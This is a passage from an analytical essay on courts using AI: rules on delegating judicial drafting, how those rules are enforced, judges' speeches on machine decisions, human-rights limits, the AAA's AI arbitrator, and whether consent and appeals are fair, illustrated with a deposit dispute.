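Brazil and Quebec differ in principle on whether a tool may draft a judge's reasons. If the deposit claim were in Brazil, the judge could enter her findings and grounds, let a tool write the paragraphs and revise them. In Quebec she would have to write them herself. Brazil's rule better fits the evidence that a judge can decide a case and then delegate the writing, provided that she does decide first. Quebec's rule protects the discipline of writing but burdens a busy court more.

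Rules on disclosing AI use vary most, from a general duty in Colombia to England, where judges need not describe their preparatory work. From December 2027, the EU rule will require Irish and Italian courts to tell the individuals concerned when they use a high-risk system to help decide a case, even though Ireland's guidelines are largely about staff telling judges.

### How anyone enforces the rules

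Few of these texts set a penalty for judges who misuse AI. Kerala's policy is an exception, since a breach can lead to disciplinary action. Brazil's National Council of Justice can audit the courts' systems and already has the power to discipline judges. The EU Act provides for large fines, but mainly for developers, and each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities. The officials who supervise the market may not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity.

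England relies on controlling the tools judges use. A judge can't search the web with software that has no web access, and the steering group can refuse to approve a product. This works well unless the judge uses a personal phone. Beyond these controls, the ordinary remedies are to appeal the judgment or complain about the judge's conduct.

Quebec's guidelines are recommendations, even though their wording shifts from "not recommended" to "must not". They create no offence and no new ground of appeal. They could still matter in a disciplinary case, because a judge who ignored a published warning has less excuse and, under the guidelines, cannot blame the tool.

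A strict rule may also lead judges to use AI secretly. The Superior Court of Québec began its pilot because several judges were already using AI without supervision. If a judge there pasted the deposit file into a public chatbot and copied its reasons into her judgment, she would break at least three of the recommendations. She would have no duty to disclose this and no log would record it, so the landlord could find out only if the chatbot invented a case. A Brazilian judge who used the court's own system would leave a record that an auditor could check.

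## Whether a machine could decide some cases

Judicial bodies now reserve decisions for a human, but some senior British judges expect exceptions for routine disputes. They mean the highest level of delegation, where software issues an order that binds both parties without a judge's approval. As a safeguard, supporters suggest that both sides could agree to use the software beforehand, or that the loser could appeal to a human judge. In the deposit claim, the tenant and the landlord might agree to let software decide within a week. Alternatively, the software might award the tenant £1,050, and the landlord could then ask a judge to review the decision.

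### Why Sir Geoffrey Vos expects machines to decide routine cases

Sir Geoffrey Vos, then head of civil justice in England and Wales, gave a speech to Scottish judges in April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*. He predicted that dedicated programs would decide many routine cases as reliably as judges, and far more quickly and cheaply. He expected courts to use them only by agreement at first, but thought that agreement would soon become automatic. In his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026), given in Sydney in August, he suggested starting with damages for personal injury or medical negligence, and with share valuations in disputes brought by minority shareholders.

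Vos (2026) also argues in *Justice for all, justice for the accused* that small disputes don't deserve the same resources as serious ones. He says most people are content with a rougher answer in a dispute about £50 than in one about millions. His main example is eBay, which claims to resolve 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention. This shows that people will use a quick online process for small sums. It is weaker evidence that they accept judgment by software, because a dispute can end without eBay's staff getting involved when the seller gives a refund.

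Vos told the Scottish judges that the government may use AI to decide the amount of a pension, but that a final court decision is a citizen's last chance to challenge the result. He therefore thinks people should give up a human judge only "with their eyes open", with fully informed consent, and after a careful debate and new legislation, even if a machine would cost less.

Vos's speeches differ on whether a court could impose a machine decision at first instance if a human judge heard appeals. In February, he treated this as possible, though he saw problems in drawing the lines, and defended a right to have humans determine "final outcomes". By August, he opposed any machine-made judicial decision without consent and made no express exception for first decisions. A court could send the deposit claim to software without the parties' consent under the February version, but either party could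 refuse under the August one.

Vos gave the Scottish judges five reasons why humans will remain necessary:

- to make final appeal decisions about people's basic rights
- to develop legal principles as society changes
- to help people understand and accept decisions that a machine makes in seconds
- to maintain confidence in the justice system, which matters as much as the precise outcome
- to explain the complexity of modern life, which is a job for lawyers

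Human judges must hear appeals and develop the law, but a lawyer or court officer could explain a machine's decision. Public confidence could be a reason for or against letting machines decide cases, because people also lose confidence in a court that takes two years to decide a £1,200 claim.

### Compensation for injuries

Vos cites in support a recent report on AI and civil justice by Le Club des Juristes, a French legal think tank. The report recommends considering algorithmic systems, including AI, for compensation cases such as personal injury. As Vos explains the idea, calculating these damages is largely mechanical once the software has every relevant recent judgment.

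Part of assessing damages is arithmetic. If both sides agree that a claimant lost five months' wages at £2,000 a month, anyone can work out that he lost £10,000. Past awards also give a reasonable range for a scar. But they don't show whether this claimant is exaggerating his back pain or will ever work again, and those questions often decide how much he gets.

Where a fixed rule can set the amount of compensation, a published table may be enough. England has used one since 2021 for most whiplash injuries from road accidents, with amounts that depend on how long the symptoms last. Unlike a language model, a table lets both sides see how the amount is set. The French proposal is most convincing for injuries that are too varied for a table but whose extent nobody disputes. It is only a recommendation to consider such systems, and a tool that advises a judge would satisfy it.

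### A machine first, with a human court above it

In his November 2026 speech on lost skills, Lord Sales of the UK Supreme Court also described two possible experiments, as Hilborne reports. In one, parties would agree to let AI decide a particular class of dispute. In the other, AI would act as a specialist first decision-maker, subject to review by a human court. He thought this might suit regulatory, planning or welfare decisions, and called low-value civil disputes another obvious field. He said more serious criminal proceedings were "plainly a very different matter", which leaves open whether AI could decide minor offences.

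The effect of the second model depends on whom the software replaces. In British welfare cases, an official normally makes the first decision and the claimant can appeal to an independent tribunal. The claimant would keep that appeal if software replaced the official, but would lose the first independent person to consider the case if it replaced the tribunal.

The reviewing court also needs enough power to correct the machine's mistakes. English courts generally review planning decisions for legal errors and don't decide again whether a building should go ahead. If the software misread a site plan, a court limited to legal questions might leave the mistake uncorrected. Lord Sales's model is therefore much safer where the court can re-examine the facts.

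Briggs (2026), another Supreme Court justice, argues in *AI and Civil Justice* that judges should not settle the question. He calls it a "democratic question" because the public would have to live with machine judges or pay for human ones. He expects a "tsunami" of small and medium claims from people who can now draft them with AI for almost nothing. The civil courts used to make a surplus of about £100 million a year, but lost it in the pandemic and have not recovered it. He thinks using AI for summaries and research would not raise judges' productivity nearly enough to cope with these claims.

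Lord Briggs guesses that taxpayers may accept a robot for a dispute over a second-hand kettle. He thinks they would want a human if the case threatened their liberty, their home, access to their children or financial ruin. The effect on the people involved is a better test than the sum in dispute. A landlord with 50 flats may hardly notice £1,200, while a tenant may need it for the deposit on the next flat. A claim for £1,200 of unpaid rent is more serious still if the landlord also wants to evict the tenant.

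Hasday (2025) warns in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* that much of the public may be unable to accept materially less accurate results, but recognises that the argument changes if robot judges prove more accurate than human ones. Leaving small cases to machines and serious ones to humans would then give the people with most at stake the less accurate judge. Anyone defending that arrangement would have to show that human judges contribute something besides accuracy.

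### What a human judge adds

Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, argues that judges must be human because judging requires empathy. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* summarises his June 2026 article in The Daily Telegraph. He accepts that AI can help judges find their way through the documents in a complex fraud case, but says that judging cannot be reduced to logic and that "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important". He also predicts that people will accept losing to a machine less readily than losing to a human.

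Empathy matters when a judge sentences someone or decides where a child will live, but it matters less when the question is whether a notice arrived within 90 days. It can also distort a decision, as it apparently did when federal judges favoured the remorseful defendant in the war crimes experiment.

The prediction about losing parties is easier to test. Vos expects younger people to be much less hostile to machine decisions. The fairness experiments by Chen and colleagues support Lord Sumption where a machine decides alone, but not where a human has the final say, even if that person's review is superficial.

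This result is a problem for anyone hoping to save money through automation, because a fully automated court would save the most but seem the least fair. However, people rating a decision don't lose £1,050 themselves, so a court running a pilot could learn more by counting how many losing parties pay without enforcement.

The American Arbitration Association and the legal research company Jus Mundi surveyed people who work in arbitration. *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that those who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. This adds little, because although experience may build trust, people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it. The association also offers AI arbitration itself.

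In California, the retired judge Kralik argues from existing law that judging is a job limited to humans "for now". The state constitution treats judges as persons and requires them to be members of the bar or former judges, and state legislation gives judges a duty to hear and decide cases. This is a good reason to think that a California court could not appoint a machine as a judge under current law. It doesn't show that Californians would be wrong to change the law, and it doesn't cover private arbitrators.

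### Fair hearings, waiver and Article 22

In Europe, the main obstacle is Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Vos thinks an AI system can probably never be such a tribunal, though he acknowledges that others disagree.

The European Court of Human Rights assesses a tribunal's independence by looking at how its members are appointed, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure and whether they appear independent. Nobody can threaten a model with dismissal, but somebody chooses it, updates it and can replace it. If that is the ministry opposing a claimant in a welfare appeal, the claimant has good reason to doubt the result. Lord Briggs adds that a few mainly American companies own the main platforms. Unlike judges, those companies have taken no oath to do justice.

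A court could answer part of this objection by controlling its own model and testing it for bias. It would still need legislation to satisfy the words "established by law". Whether a tribunal must consist of human beings is still an open question, and Vos expects pressure to amend the rules.

People can give up some of their Article 6 rights. Lord Sales noted that the case law already recognises a waiver if it is properly informed and voluntary, and arbitration depends on this. In *Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights held that Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, had not accepted arbitration freely, because she could not compete professionally otherwise. The arbitration therefore had to provide the guarantees of Article 6. A tenant who must accept an AI judge to rent a flat could make a similar argument.

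Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also gives individuals the right not to have software alone make a decision that changes their legal position or affects them to a similar degree. Vos said the article seems to prevent such decisions, but it allows them if a contract makes them necessary, if legislation authorises them with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Someone who consents can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

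Legislation would be the safest basis for a court because, according to the regulation's preamble, people are unlikely to consent freely when a public authority has much more power than they do. A court might not avoid Article 22 by adding a human signature. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score could be a decision if lenders relied heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a machine's drafts if a judge approved every one unread. The article protects only individuals, so it could cover the tenant but not a corporate landlord. The UK loosened its own version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

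### The AI arbitrator step by step

Private arbitration already comes close to machine judging. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched an "AI arbitrator" for construction cases. It was open to two-party disputes that could be decided on documents alone, and the AAA has since added commercial cases. The table is based on the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in the version effective from 18 February, and details of the analysis stage come from the AAA's web page *AI Arbitrator*.

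| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The claimant outlines the dispute, states the sum and pays $2,500 | None set |
| Consent | The respondent agrees to the process and may file a short response | 10 business days |
| Submissions | The claimant sends arguments and evidence, then the respondent does | 10 business days each |
| Reply | The claimant replies, and the respondent may reply on any counterclaim | 10 business days each |
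| Feedback | The AI summarises the claims, evidence and law, and both parties comment | Not fixed in the rules |
| Analysis | The AI summarises and analyses the key issues, and a human arbitrator edits and comments | Within the award deadline |
| Draft award | The AI writes a proposed decision with brief reasons | Within the award deadline |
| Final award | The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites any part, then signs | 5 business days after the feedback deadline |

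This takes up to nine weeks plus the feedback stage if there is no counterclaim or extension. The $2,500 fee, which includes the human arbitrator's pay, may be cheap for builders. But it is more than the whole £1,200 in the deposit claim, so the service would be useless to the tenant.

The feedback stage is worth copying because it lets parties correct the summary before anyone relies on it. An AAA official quoted by Mayer Brown (2025) said that parties often feel an arbitrator has not understood their evidence or arguments. If the AI left out the tenant's photographs, the tenant could object at once instead of discovering the omission in the decision.

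Both parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision" when they choose the process. The association nevertheless promises on its web page that a human always decides the outcome. Under the levels of delegation, the AI arbitrator proposes the outcome, and how much the human contributes depends on how thoroughly they review it. The human sees the issues and the analysis before the draft award, which is better than receiving only a finished decision. But the parties never see the analysis or the draft, so they can't tell how much the human changed.

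They also have little chance to find out later. The parties agree not to call the human arbitrator as a witness, and they cannot hold the arbitrator or the association liable. After the award, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. If the AI misreads a contract and the human misses the mistake, the losing party has to go to court, where the grounds for cancelling an award are narrow. Vos said in his speech *AI in Arbitration* (2026) that what happens when such a process goes wrong is a bigger question than whether to permit it.

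The American Arbitration Association has published few results for its AI arbitrator. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, dated three weeks before the launch and so before the first real case, gave savings of "35% or greater" and decisions 20–25% faster, from early testing. In December 2026 the association's web page advertised the same 20–25% and savings of 35–45%. Neither page gives the number of cases decided, how often the human changed the draft, or how often the result was right.

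A supporter is more candid in *The AI Arbitrator*, an article on the American Arbitration Association's site. Asked whether AI can decide any type of arbitral dispute yet, the writer answers "I do not know" and wants to find out by trying. That is reasonable if the companies involved agree to the experiment and the association publishes what it learns.

The association also offers a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same technology. According to the American Arbitration Association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator*, the simulator gives one party a non-binding simulated decision to help with planning and settlement. This could encourage sensible settlements, but unless the association prevents it, a party might also test different versions of its argument until one won in the simulation, then file that version.

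### Whether consent is free when the alternative is a long wait

Suppose a county court offers the tenant a judge in two years or software next week. The tenant needs the money for another flat, so they choose the software. They may fully understand the choice and still feel they had none. A court that can't provide a judge within a reasonable time is already failing one part of Article 6, and it would be using that failure to get the tenant to waive another part.

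Pechstein had less choice than the tenant, because she had to accept arbitration or give up her career, while the tenant can wait for a human judge. But Vos expects people to agree to machines because human justice is slow and expensive. As delays put more pressure on the tenant to agree, their agreement becomes weaker evidence that they trust the software.

A system that requires both sides to agree will often fail the people who most need a quick decision, because the other side can refuse. The landlord is holding the £1,200 and may be happy to wait two years, so he has little reason to agree. In the AAA's scheme, a refusal sends the case to ordinary arbitration if the parties' contract requires arbitration. A court could penalise the landlord for refusing, but then his consent would not be free.

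Consent is even weaker when given before a dispute arises. Vos can imagine AI arbitration clauses becoming widespread in contracts, and two large companies with lawyers can negotiate one sensibly. But a tenant given the same clause in a long tenancy agreement will probably sign without thinking about future disputes. The AAA does better by asking the respondent to agree after the claimant files, even if their contract already provides for arbitration.

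People also need to know which model will decide. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* ran the same 99 disputes between consumers and a platform through two versions of Claude, Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8. The two reached the same result in 88 disputes. In 10 of the other 11, a win for the consumer under Opus 4.7 became a win for the platform under Opus 4.8, and the platform's overall share of wins rose from 86% to 95%. The newer version was stricter about requiring claimants to prove their case with documents.

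The newer version may have applied the law more correctly, but a consumer who had agreed to "an AI decision" could not have known that an update would change their chance of winning. Unlike a consumer with one dispute, a platform with thousands can learn which version favours it. For consent to be informed, the agreement should therefore specify the version and include its test results, including how often each type of party wins.

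A court that wanted convincing consent to a decision by software would ask for it after the dispute began and let either side withdraw until the result was ready. It would also publish the waiting time for a judge and keep that time from growing as the software took more cases. Otherwise, the government could cut the number of judges and then claim that people who chose the software to avoid the longer wait preferred it to a judge.

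### Whether an appeal helps people who cannot afford one

Suppose software decides 10,000 small claims and gets 4% wrong, so 400 people lose unfairly. If one in ten of them appeals and all those appeals succeed, judges correct 40 decisions and 360 stand. Even if appealing were easy and free, and half of them did it, 200 wrong decisions would stand. The people who don't appeal are likely to be those with the least money, time or confidence. Vos wants a human to have the final decision, but a tenant who can't afford an appeal will in practice get only the machine's.

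A more promising idea comes from the AAA's rules, under which parties can agree at the start that the award will be advisory, and nobody may then cite it as evidence in other proceedings. A court could similarly send both sides the software's decision and make it binding only if neither asked for a judge within, say, 28 days. Asking for a judge should be free, and the judge should hear the case from the beginning without seeing the software's answer, which could sway the judge's decision.

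This would let anyone who wanted a human decision have one, but it would reduce the savings. If half of the losing parties asked for a judge, the court would still have to hear half of its cases. The landlord might ask every time to delay payment, although the court could require him to pay the disputed money into court first.

Silence would also be unreliable evidence that the parties accepted the result, because some people would miss the letter or not understand it. Courts already make serious mistakes when nobody responds, as the audit of default judgments in Los Angeles found. Judges should therefore check a random sample of undisputed decisions as well as those that someone challenges.

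### Who develops the law if machines decide the small cases

Appeal courts can develop the law only from cases that reach them, and many of those start small. Doing without a county court's ruling on a carpet could therefore matter, even though the ruling doesn't bind other courts. Suppose tenants begin charging electric bikes indoors and the chargers mark the walls. One judge rules that the marks are damage, but another rules that they are fair wear and tear. The landlord in the second case appeals, and a higher court gives an answer that everyone can use.

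Kralik values this disagreement because, he argues, trial judges' different views of a new problem help the higher courts reach a better-informed rule. He was objecting to the company Learned Hand, whose chief executive hopes people will get the same justice in Richmond, Virginia, as in Richmond, California. If one model decides every charger case the same way, its first answer could become the rule without any judge having considered it.

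Uniform decisions treat people with similar cases alike and make results easier to predict. A landlord who knows that he will lose over the charger marks has no reason to keep the deposit, so many disputes might never start. These benefits are greatest where the law is settled, so a court could let software handle familiar questions and send new ones to a judge. However, someone would have to recognise which questions are new, and software may miss a new question if an old answer seems to fit.

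A better system would also send some cases to judges at random. If software decided 10,000 deposit claims a year, judges could hear 200 of them without seeing its answer and publish full reasons. The judges would stay in practice, and appeal courts would have human decisions to review. Lawyers could compare the two sets of results and find where the model had gone wrong or the law needed to change. The parties in those 200 cases would wait longer for a decision, so the court should hear them first and waive their fees.

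Private AI arbitration doesn't help develop the law, because the American Arbitration Association (AAA) keeps its cases and awards confidential. If a builder wins an argument about a new type of contract, other builders can't read the decision. If most construction disputes moved to AI arbitration, courts would hear fewer of the cases they need to keep construction law up to date.
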